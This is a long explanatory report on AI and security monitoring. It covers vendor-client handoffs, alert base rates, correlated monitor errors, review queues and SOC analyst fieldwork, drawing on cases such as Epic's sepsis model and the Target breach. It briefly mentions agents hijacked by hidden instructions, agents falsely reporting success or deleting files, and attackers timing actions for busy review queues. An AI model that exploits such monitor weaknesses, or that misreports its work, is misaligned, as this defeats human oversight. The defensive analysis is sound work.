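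The model's AUC was only 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, it would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its recall was 33% and its precision 12%.

Even the correct alerts often came too late to add anything, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients the model correctly identified. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. A vendor's AUC doesn't measure this problem because it is calculated without considering what doctors already know.

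The two sets of figures probably differed partly because the vendor and the hospital defined sepsis differently. Epic had developed the model using billing codes, which hospitals record for payment and which match clinical criteria only roughly. Hospitals could not easily see this difference from an AUC in a document.

Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. This is a fair point about any single threshold, but tuning changes which scores count as alerts. It can't raise the AUC of 0.63, which already covers every possible threshold. Epic was also making tuning the client's responsibility. A university hospital has statisticians who can do it, but a small hospital may not.

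The Michigan hospital had a committee for clinical AI with the authority to switch the model off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the committee did so in April 2020, after the model had begun to raise too many false alerts. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean. In a second study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The software had not changed, so a client that watched only for new versions would have had no warning.

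In 2022 Epic revised the model. According to the health news site STAT, the new version depended less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began to recommend that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it in care. By making local data part of the product, Epic conceded a good deal to the critics, but it also gave hospitals more work.

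*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later study from Michigan, suggests that local validation is easy to get wrong. It found that the original model's apparent accuracy depended heavily on including predictions made after doctors had started to suspect sepsis. Without those predictions, the model did about as well as chance. Much of its earlier success seems to have come from picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicions. The equivalent mistake with an alignment monitor would be to count an alert as a success when it came after an engineer had stopped the agent.

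### Language models in hospitals

Hospitals now also use language models to summarise records, draft notes and answer questions. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of monitoring a tool like the sepsis model does not suit language models. A sepsis model does one job and was trained on a known group of patients, so a hospital can check whether its own patients still resemble that group. A language model does many jobs, and the hospital usually doesn't know what it was trained on.

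They propose that hospitals monitor capabilities, such as summarising or translating, instead of each task separately. In their example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write up conversations with patients and draft discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each of the three, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the model drops information once the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input then helps all three tasks.

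A hypothetical example shows why this could work. Suppose each of three tasks normally produces four such reports a month, and seven after a hidden change. If reports arrive independently, a single task would reach seven or more by chance in about one month in nine, so a busy analyst could easily ignore the increase. Together, the three tasks would produce 21 reports instead of the normal 12, and 21 or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 86.

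Kellogg and colleagues also list "limited insight and control over vendor LLMs" among the obstacles to fixing a problem, and note that a hospital may not know when a vendor updates a model's weights. They recommend that hospitals stay in regular contact with vendors and keep example inputs from every task, so that staff can check whether a fault affects several tasks and whether a fix works on all of them. They also want hospitals to decide in advance who is accountable for finding the cause of a fault and who needs to know if the model goes offline.

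Switching a model off can be hard because staff who have relied on it for months may be out of practice at doing the work themselves. A proposed remedy is for professionals to regularly do the most important tasks without AI. This would take time that hospitals presumably hoped to save, but a monitor that shows a model is failing is of little use to an operator who can't switch the model off.

All of this is a proposal, and the summarising example is hypothetical. Kellogg and colleagues do not report a hospital that found more faults this way or fixed them faster. Their reasons for expecting problems are stronger than their evidence for the remedy, because the Epic case had already shown that a vendor's figures can mislead a client, and a product built on a language model may also change without notice.

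### Outsourced security monitoring

Many organisations pay another company to watch their computer systems for attacks. Unlike in the hospital case, the vendor supplies people as well as software. The vendor's analysts see attacks on many clients, so they get far more practice at recognising them than one client's staff could, but they know much less about what is normal at any particular client.

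Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009) interviewed analysts and examined their tools for the field study *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection*. They distinguish general expertise in networks and security from what they call situated expertise, the knowledge of one network and how people use it. Analysts need both, and while a course or a previous job can teach the general part, they learn the situated part mostly by working on the network. For instance, an analyst might learn that a burst of traffic every Sunday night is only a backup. A provider's analyst who doesn't know this has to investigate the traffic or ask the client.

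The same difficulty now arises with AI agents. When coding agents set off Sophos' security rules, the customer, not Sophos, knew that an employee was using the agent. If the customer has not told the provider which agents it uses and what they may do, the provider's analysts must infer this from suspicious-looking behaviour.

Clients have the opposite weakness, because they know their own systems but may not recognise an attack or understand an alert. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs how thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target in 2013. Target had recently installed good detection software from the security company FireEye. A team in Bangalore watched the alerts and passed serious ones to Target's security centre in Minneapolis.

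The tool detected the thieves' software, and the team in Bangalore notified the centre in Minneapolis, which did not act in time. The alerts gave the malicious software only a generic name, which did not make its importance obvious. The tool could also have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had reportedly switched this function off. Security teams often do this so that a person makes the decision, which is sensible only if that person is ready to decide.

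At Target, the detection and the first handoff worked, but the people with authority then received a warning and apparently did not see why it was urgent. A contract that obliges a vendor to "notify the client" would not have prevented this. The vendor also has to explain what the alert means, and the client has to confirm that someone is dealing with it.

*Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) uses an economic model to analyse how outsourcing can weaken a provider's incentive to look for its own failures. If one provider is paid both to prevent attacks and to detect them, every attack it detects is also evidence that its prevention failed, so it has less reason to search hard. Hiring a second provider for detection removes this conflict but creates others, and the client loses the benefits of having one company do both. The model doesn't show how often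 real providers behave this way, but a client that relies on its vendor to count what the vendor's own tool missed has a similar problem.

### What a handoff has to transfer

A client needs to test the tool on its own data before relying on it, and should keep the test so that it can run it again. If a filter for personal data catches all 300 real cases in a test, the client can be about 95% confident that its recall is at least 99%, because a filter with exactly 99% recall would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If one message in 100 contains personal data, someone has to read about 30,000 messages to find 300 cases. Checking only the messages that the filter flagged would be quicker, but it wouldn't show what the filter missed.

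The vendor can help design the test, but the client should label the examples or hire someone independent to do it. The labellers also need to agree on what counts as a case. Epic and the Michigan researchers would have got different results even on the same patients if one had used billing codes and the other clinical criteria.

Someone at the client should own the threshold, because the client bears the consequences of misses and has to staff the response to alerts. The vendor should explain what each setting is likely to do, and the owner should record the chosen setting, the reason for it and the expected number of alerts. A large departure from that number is a reason to look again. Such a departure would have been a useful warning in the spring of 2020, when sepsis alerts rose while the number of patients fell. The owner also needs the authority to turn the tool off, or quick access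 to someone who has it.

Vendors usually know more than clients about how their tools fail, and some of this knowledge is easy to lose. In the Rakuten tests, for example, Goodfire split messages into sections of 128 tokens, partly because probes can do worse on longer texts. A client's engineer who didn't know this might lengthen the sections to simplify the software. The software would still run, but the filter might start to miss things. A written list of known failures should therefore include the settings a client must not change without testing, along with the languages, formats and kinds of data the vendor never tried.

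Clients that use probes especially need notice of model updates, because a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Rakuten can replace its customer-facing model without changing the filter, since the filter reads the sidecar. If it replaces the sidecar, it needs a new SAE and new probes. A client of a closed model has less control and should ask the developer for notice before the weights change. It can also run a fixed set of examples every week and check whether the overall error rate has changed, since single answers from a language model vary even without an update.

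The client also needs a contact at the vendor who can answer technical questions, and must know when that person is available. The route that Transluce agreed with OpenAI, from a contact to executives to a board committee, suits a dispute about access but would be too slow for an agent that is deleting files at night. An urgent route needs a phone number that somebody answers, an agreed response time, and a rule for what the client does until the vendor responds. Some laws also divide duties between the suppliers and users of AI systems, but they don't specify whom an analyst should call.

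The vendor and client should also agree in advance on what evidence they can exchange. If Rakuten's filter misses an address, the message itself would help Goodfire most, but it contains a customer's personal data. Someone at Rakuten would have to write a substitute message with an invented address, check that the filter misses that address too, and send the substitute to Goodfire.

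## What the arithmetic of rare events implies for staffing

A client also has to decide how many people will read the alerts, which depends largely on how rare real cases are and how often the monitor flags harmless ones.

### From error rates to reviewer hours

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Out of N sessions, N·b are real cases, and the monitor flags a share r of them. The other N·(1 − b) are harmless, and it flags a share f of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

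precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

A hypothetical company runs 10 million agent sessions, and in 10 of them the agent does something seriously wrong. The company's monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.09%. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 1,670 hours, close to a year's work for one person.

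Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for a small computer network with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if recall fell to 70%. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real. He expected operators to start ignoring the alarms well before that point, although he had no experiments on security staff to support this.

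When real cases are rare, a lower false-positive rate is usually more useful than slightly higher recall. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested monitors for agents that have followed an attacker's hidden instructions. One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. With Llama 3.3 it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of harmless ones, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 it flagged 88% and 4%. If attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, precision would be about 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

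A precision figure from a vendor's test can be very misleading. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test samples, far more than most companies will ever see. Precision also depends on which harmless runs the test includes. Another of their detectors flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those chosen to resemble attacks. Its precision at a 2% attack rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

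The false-positive rate must also be measured in the unit that people review. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the chance that a monitor flags a safe sequence at any step. If a monitor checks 100 steps in a harmless session and each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, it will flag about 9.5% of harmless sessions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). In the invented example, the company would get about 950,000 false alerts instead of 10,000.

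### Adding a second stage

A common remedy is to have a slower, more careful monitor check the first one's alerts before a person sees them. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and rejects 99% of the false ones. About 8 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, and reviewing them takes 18 hours. The company misses about one more real case, since the two stages together catch 81% of real cases. OpenAI's layers of automated review follow the same principle, which Kramár and colleagues trace to object-detection software from 2001.

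Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, so a harmless session that the first stage wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless session to be flagged by the second. *Agentic Security* (2026), an analysis of AI tools for authorised test attacks, gives an example in which a second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. That gain shrinks as the second stage repeats more of the first stage's mistakes, and disappears if it repeats them all.

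Independence is doubtful because the second stage sees only sessions that already looked suspicious, while its 99% may come from a test on ordinary traffic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checks make the same mistake. For false alarms it becomes:

share of harmless sessions that fool both = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

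Here f₁ and f₂ are the two false-positive rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With f₁ at 0.1%, f₂ at 1% and no correlation, 100 false alerts remain, as before. With a correlation of 0.1, about 3,200 remain, which take about 540 hours to review. At about 0.31, the highest correlation possible with these rates, the second stage rejects none of the first stage's false alerts.

Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.25 to 0.28 between pairs of models judging whether statements were true. Those models made errors far more often than the monitors in the example, so we can't assume the same figures apply to the monitors. Still, the correlations are a reason for a client to test the second stage on alerts the first stage actually raised.

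If the two stages miss the same real cases, the effect depends on how the company combines them. In the example, a person sees a session only if both stages flag it. If each stage misses 10% of real cases, recall is 90% when they miss the same ones and 81% when their misses are independent. If the company instead runs two monitors side by side and reviews anything that either flags, independent monitors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss only 1%. If they miss the same cases, they still miss 10%, and the second monitor adds false alarms without catching any more real cases.

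Real monitors tend to miss the same things. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that a model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same request more often than they would have if their misses were independent. The best single monitor missed 153 requests when set to flag 1% of harmless traffic. The best pair missed 108, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless traffic, and at that rate the best single monitor would have missed only 116.

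Buying the second monitor from a different company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the errors were less correlated, but the share of false statements that both models accepted hardly changed. Probes also erred together about as often as expected from their accuracy and the correlation between text outputs, so reading activations did not make the checks independent.

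Adding more monitors helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models answer questions about how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about two independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2). On one set of questions, the panel's unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time.

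### How delay grows with load

Alerts don't arrive at the moment a reviewer becomes free, so some have to wait. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which has one reviewer, alerts arriving at random at a steady average rate, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If u is the load, meaning the share of the time the reviewer is busy, then:

mean wait = u / (1 − u) × mean review time

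With ten-minute reviews, a reviewer who gets 4.8 alerts an hour is at 80% load, and the mean wait is 40 minutes. At 5.7 alerts an hour, the load is 95% and the mean wait is 190 minutes, so less than one extra alert an hour adds two and a half hours to the mean wait.

Many alerts wait much longer than the average. Suppose the company wants every review to begin within 30 minutes. At 75% load the mean wait is 30 minutes, but about 35% of alerts wait longer than that. To start 95% of reviews in time, the reviewer could spend only about 35% of their time on reviews. They could do other work between reviews, but only work they can drop at once.

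When two reviewers, each at 80% load, take alerts from a shared queue, the mean wait for an alert is about 18 minutes, compared with 40 when each has a separate queue. This favors having one team cover several products, although its members would then need to know what the agents in each product are for.

Waits would be half as long as the model predicts if every review took exactly ten minutes. They would be longer when alerts come in bursts, as they often do, for instance when someone changes a threshold or one faulty agent starts many copies of itself. The model also leaves out shifts, breaks and reviewers who hurry when the queue is long. Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia, in *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management*, describe how a security operations center with too few analysts for its volume of alerts develops a backlog, which leaves the network open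 to attack.

For a small client, the need for cover may matter more than the number of alerts. The 18 hours of review in the two-stage example would take one person about half a week. But if agents run day and night and an alert can't wait until morning, someone has to be available for all 168 hours of the week. That takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays. They can't all be beginners. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* that the quality of the analysis depends on the team's mix of expertise.

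### Choosing the threshold

Choosing a threshold and deciding whether to add a second stage both mean weighing missed cases against reviewer hours. Without a second stage, the company in the example would find about 0.9 more real cases on average and spend about 1,650 more hours on review. The extra review would not be worthwhile if the agent's worst mistake is to delete files that have backups, but it might be if the agent could send patients' records to a stranger.

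*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) calculates the costs of this choice for an SAE-based monitor that checks draft replies to customers. It assumes that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42, so an alert is worth reviewing if it has more than about a 1 in 120 chance of being real. With errors in 2% of drafts, the cheapest option was the SAE monitor alone at a high threshold. With errors in 20%, it was cheaper to add a second, simpler monitor and flag any draft that either one picked out. A threshold that suits one client may therefore be wrong for another.

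Reviewers usually find fewer failures with each additional hour. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a lightweight detector for agents that wrongly report success. Flagging the most suspicious 5% of runs caught 51% of these failures. Flagging 10% caught 72%, but half of those flags were false. In 1,000 runs, reviewers would therefore find about 35 failures in the first 50 reviews and 15 in the next 50. Someone who knows how much harm a failure does can decide whether the second 50 reviews are worthwhile.

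The person who sets the alert threshold also needs to know how many alerts the team can handle. A low threshold may be right given the harm a missed case could do, but if it produces twice as many alerts as people can review, real cases will sit unread in the queue. That person therefore has to be able to hire reviewers, or at least talk to someone who can.

Capacity also changes from hour to hour. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study how social networks choose which posts to send to human reviewers. They argue that fixed thresholds are inefficient because each post sent for review delays the others. Their method sends a post only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to software exceeds the estimated harm from delaying other posts, which rises with the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this worked much better than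 rules that ignored the queue.

Such a rule has a weakness when applied to misbehaving agents, because a case is less likely to reach a person when the team is busy. An attacker could create that situation on purpose or wait for it. Axelsson cites a 1948 observation that the time to try to get past an alarm system is while the site is operating normally, because staff are then more used to false alarms and likely to be laxer if it goes off. A safer version would exempt the most serious kinds of alert from the rule.

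### Estimating missed cases

Reviewers who see only alerts can't tell whether the monitor has missed 1 case or 1,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a language model checking an AI agent's conversations flagged no faults in one set of them. The standard formula for correcting a monitor's count requires its recall, the share of real cases it catches, and can't correct a count of zero, so people have to judge some of the conversations independently.

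The company can have someone read a random sample of unflagged sessions, but this takes a lot of time when real cases are rare. Suppose a reviewer spends 500 hours reading 3,000 sessions and finds no real cases. The company can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged sessions are real cases. In 10 million sessions, there could still be almost 10,000 missed cases. To be equally confident that there are fewer than ten, reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million sessions without finding a real case, which would take about 430,000 hours.

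Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Needle in a Haystack* that the sample needed to estimate recall is inversely proportional to the base rate. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, put the number of confirmed cases needed for a usable estimate at about 100. If 10% of transcripts contain a case, someone has to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. At one case per million, someone would have to read 100 million, ten times as many sessions as the company has.

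An audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, had this difficulty even with a much higher base rate. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports the audit, and most of its authors, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, work at Slingshot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the monitor had rated them, and found signs of suicide or self-harm risk in 6. The monitor had flagged all 6, but with so few cases its true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

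Sampling some sessions more heavily than others makes better use of the readers' time. Mohl and colleagues aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. They still struggled to reach 100 confirmed cases. The weights make the estimate unstable. If someone reads one in every 10,000 unflagged sessions and finds a single real case, that case counts as 10,000 missed cases, and the estimated recall drops sharply.

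Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the sampling as labels come in, so that people read more of the sessions likely to improve the estimate. A simpler version is to read sessions that scored just below the threshold. The Ash team read 318 such conversations and found no at-risk user who had gone without crisis resources. Reading these sessions is a good way to find near misses, but it won't find an agent whose misbehaviour got a very low score, so some of the sample has to come from the sessions the monitor rated safest.

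The company can also have staff provoke misbehaviour in test sessions and count how many of these planted cases the monitor flags. Reviewing a hundred planted cases takes the same effort however rare real ones are, so this is probably the only practical way to measure precisely the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches when real cases occur at a rate of one per million. The result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour that staff thought to provoke.

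## Interviews and fieldwork in security operations centres

Researchers who have interviewed SOC analysts, or taken jobs alongside them, found that analysts differ a good deal in their skills, their permissions and even what they call a false alarm. The staffing calculations, by contrast, assume that reviewers are interchangeable and read the last alert of a shift as carefully as the first. Few SOCs let outsiders in, so the studies are small.

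### Who does what in a SOC

A typical SOC has 2 to 10 staff, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes how many SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts watch incoming alerts, do an initial investigation, and pass on whatever is beyond their skill or job description. Tier 2 analysts work out which systems an attack has affected, and can block an activity or deactivate an account. Large organisations may have further tiers that search for attacks no tool has flagged.

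Somebody also has to decide what sets off an alert, a job known as detection engineering. It includes writing rules, working out what normal activity looks like, and adjusting thresholds. Managers choose the tools, set the performance measures and ask for the budget. A team that runs model monitors has similar jobs to fill:

| SOC role | Equivalent task with a model monitor |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 triage | Read a flagged session, compare it with what the user asked for, and close it or pass it on |
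| Tier 2 investigation | Reconstruct what the agent did, look for related sessions, and pause the agent or revoke its passwords |
| Tier 3 search | Look through unflagged sessions for misbehaviour that no monitor covers |
| Detection engineering | Write the monitor's instructions, set its threshold, and test what it misses |
| Management | Decide on staffing, performance measures, and who may switch a model off |

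One person may do several of these jobs, as in SOCs without tiers, where each analyst handles a case from start to finish. An analyst told Kokulu and colleagues that tiered SOCs restrict what junior staff can see, in case they make a mistake. A company that monitors agents may also want to restrict access because transcripts contain private data, but a Tier 1 reader needs to see the user's original request to judge whether the agent followed it.

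### Where analysts and managers disagree

Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people from 46 companies and interviewed the 18 who agreed, 8 analysts and 10 managers, for about 45 minutes each. The most common complaint overall, which 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers raised, was that they didn't know everything on their own network. One manager had no full inventory of the company's equipment, which slowed every response. For a company that uses AI agents, the equivalent inventory is a list of the agents its staff run and what each one may do.

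On four other problems the groups differed widely:

| Problem | Analysts who reported it | Managers who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Tools that malfunction | 38% | 67% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Poor performance measures | 50% | 10% |

With so few people in each group, one person shifts a percentage by at least 10 points, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the pattern is plausible. Managers wanted faster responses and expected automation to provide them, while half the analysts thought their managers were measuring the wrong things. One analyst called the number of events a useless measure that makes a SOC look as if it is improving. Another interviewee was unhappy with the team's threat data but had no way to suggest changes to a supervisor.

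The same disagreement could easily arise over a model monitor. If a manager counts closed alerts, an operator who closes them without reading the transcript will look like the best on the team.

Fifteen of the 18 interviewees did not consider false positives a major problem, and all of them dealt with false positives by adjusting the rules as they went. One manager said he could get rid of every false positive if asked, but would then miss some real attacks.

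### Alarms that are correct but harmless

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, reported nearly the opposite. They surveyed 20 SOC workers, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and 2 disagreed. They then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, most of them in Britain, and found that "false positive" had two meanings.

Some of these alarms were wrong. A security tool at one company looked for the words "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. One of the company's customers sold furniture, including drop tables, and every sale of one set off an attack alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because real attackers use the command.

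Other alarms were correct but harmless, which one analyst called benign triggers. For example, a tool might correctly report that a computer runs an old version of Java with known weaknesses, but the company already knows this and keeps the old version because other software needs it. One analyst estimated that 99% of alarms were false positives, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these were benign triggers. They did not count alarms, so this conclusion depends on what a few experienced people remembered. It may still explain much of the conflict with the earlier study, since an analyst who excludes benign triggers will report far fewer false positives.

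The two kinds of alarm need different fixes. Suppose a monitor reports that an agent has deleted customer accounts. If the agent only deleted rows from a practice database, the alarm is false, and a detection engineer should improve the monitor. If the agent deleted real accounts at a manager's request, the monitor worked, and somebody needs to give it or its operator information about the request. Making the monitor less sensitive to deletions would stop these alerts, but it would also hide deletions that nobody requested.

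A vendor can measure the first kind of error on its own test data, but not the second, which depends on what each client allows. Alahmadi and colleagues want vendors and researchers to report the two separately, which would help a client estimate how many alerts it will have to read.

Analysts often lacked the information they needed to recognise a benign trigger. One SOC investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that even the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling either team. Analysts at another SOC were puzzled when a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, until they learned that the customer had different working hours.

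Vendors made this harder by keeping their detection methods secret. An analyst might get one sentence about an alarm and no reason for it, and one interviewee said he couldn't respect a tool whose alarms came without an explanation. OpenAI's alerts to clients could provoke the same reaction, because they give a category of concern but sometimes no reason.

### Burnout and alert fatigue

People in interviews may not notice, or may not admit, how they really work. A group of computer scientists and an anthropologist therefore trained students in fieldwork methods and had them take jobs as analysts. The group's first study of burnout, *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, 2015), drew on six months in a corporate SOC. The researchers then checked their explanation against notes from a university SOC and found that it fitted those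 too.

Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues had done four years of fieldwork in five SOCs by the time they published *Humans Are Dynamic* (2017). They had expected urgent investigations and quick teamwork, and were surprised by how bored everybody was. The first fieldworker had to search 70 gigabytes of daily logs to find out which computer and user each alert concerned. He handled at least 15 alerts a day, at about ten minutes each, and burned out within a few weeks.

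Fifteen alerts take about two and a half hours, so the analyst would have had plenty of time in the queueing model. The number of alerts can't have been the whole problem. The researchers blame a cycle in which managers don't trust unskilled analysts with access to sensitive systems. Without access, analysts can only follow the written procedure, so they learn little and remain unskilled. The 2017 article begins with a composite character, Adam, who is repeatedly told "no access" when he tries to check something. He learns to pass on anything difficult because his managers judge him by the number of events he closes.

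The fieldworkers built a tool that looked up the basic facts and filled in the report automatically, which cut a ten-minute task to ten seconds. When the manager saw how easy the work had become, he gave it to a compliance specialist who had no background in malicious software and still found the tool too technical. The fieldworkers redesigned the screens with his help, and he eventually learned a new skill. Companies that buy a simple dashboard for a complicated probe may also give it to someone without the right background, because they see that it is easy to use and overlook how hard its output is to judge.

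This fieldwork is good evidence that boredom and lack of access can wear people out even when there are few alerts. It doesn't show how common that is, and the researchers tested the new tool in only one SOC.

Other writers put more emphasis on volume. *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, attributes alert fatigue to false positives, too many separate tools, manual triage, rising alert numbers and staff shortages. It also cites a 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* as finding four structural categories of causes. Vectra's own list leaves out what an analyst is allowed to do, a factor that Sundaramurthy and colleagues consider central and that a vendor can't change.

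To cope with too many poor alerts, some analysts write a rule that suppresses a whole type of alert, or read only those that the tool rates as severe, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the problem. A skilled attacker can exploit either habit. The survey's remedies are mostly technical: filtering and ranking alerts, grouping related ones, and adding context.

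It is hard to say how widespread these habits are. A practitioner writing for Security Boulevard (2024) collected circulating figures, including one that 40% of SOC teams "ignore alerts entirely". He found many of them conflicting or useless, and doubted that any single factor explains why the problem has lasted more than 25 years. A company planning its staffing would learn more by recording for a month how long its analysts spend on each alert than from these figures.

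### Whether analysts can explain their decisions

Operators usually leave a short note when they close an alert. Moosmann and colleagues tested how far a reader could rely on these notes. They searched 257 documents for earlier studies that had asked SOC staff to justify their decisions, and found only one that came close, which involved four analysts.

In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts from one SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe investigated six cases that had occurred there some weeks before. They had 30 minutes, their usual tools and access, and no help from colleagues or AI. For each case they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and write down why. Three reviewers then assessed the explanations against the known cause, and initially agreed on 82% of their ratings. The reviewers accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or if it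 would help another analyst.

| What caused the alarm | Real threat? | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned scan by the company's own security scanner | No | 12 | 8 |
| Software developers' ordinary traffic | No | 11 | 1 |
| Computer contacting an attacker's server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | No | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable wifi connection | No | 9 | 3 |
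| Malicious script on a computer | Yes | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. They gave a reason for 57 of these decisions, and only 22 of the reasons (39%) identified the actual cause. (The case-by-case counts add up to 23, a small discrepancy in the paper.)

Four of the six alarms were false, so someone who dismissed every case without looking would have scored 67%, which makes the analysts' 83% less impressive. On the two real threats, the analysts made the right decision 19 times out of 24, or 79%.

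Some analysts gave weak explanations that copied the name of the alarm or the tool's own output. One wrote that the action had been prevented, so it was OK. Eleven analysts correctly decided that nothing was wrong with the developers' traffic, but only one could say why, and some confirmed that it had simply felt normal.

Confident or experienced participants did not always give good explanations. Someone with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest, while an analyst who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good ones. The best performers compared several log entries with the database of the company's computers. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or that database, and they had trouble finding it in the time available.

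Five minutes per case is short, as most participants said. Some may have understood a case well but written a poor sentence about it because they had little practice writing explanations. The study also covers only one SOC, and the researchers don't claim that other SOCs would do as badly.

Even the right answer was debatable in one case. Moosmann and colleagues count the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but they call it a true one in a footnote because that particular machine should never have sent such traffic. An analyst who wrote "normal Windows traffic" would have identified the traffic correctly but missed that it was abnormal for that machine.

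### What a closing note should contain

A note reading "false positive, closed" shows that somebody made a decision, but not that they checked anything. This matters to the next shift, which may see the same alarm, to an auditor who wants to know whether the team reviews alerts properly, and to whoever adjusts the rules. If an analyst dismisses an alarm correctly but for the wrong reason, and an engineer suppresses similar alarms based on that reason, the tool may stop reporting real attacks.

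A useful note gives the cause and the evidence for it, for instance that the traffic came from the company's scanner and matched its schedule. For an agent that deleted accounts, the note should identify the instruction that permitted the deletion. A supervisor can test the notes by removing the decision from some of them and asking a second analyst what they would conclude. Moosmann and colleagues recommend regular practice in explaining decisions, and tools that show the relevant facts next to the alarm.

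Better notes take longer to write. The reviewer in the queueing example gets 4.8 alerts an hour and spends ten minutes on each. If a proper note adds two minutes, the load rises from 80% to 96%, and the mean wait rises from 40 minutes to almost five hours. A team that wants full notes on every alert will therefore probably need more people. Otherwise, it could require full notes only for serious alerts and a random sample of the rest.

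### Alerts that nobody acted on at Target

The 2013 data theft from Target is probably the best-known example of a company that received the right alerts and did nothing. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by Senate Commerce Committee staff, reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses.

The thieves entered Target's network on November 12, using a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By the end of the month they had installed software on most of the company's payment terminals to copy customers' card details. Around November 28, Target's antivirus program detected suspicious behaviour on one of its servers. On November 30 the thieves installed software to move the stolen data out of the network, and the FireEye detection tool raised its first urgent alerts, which flagged the same server.

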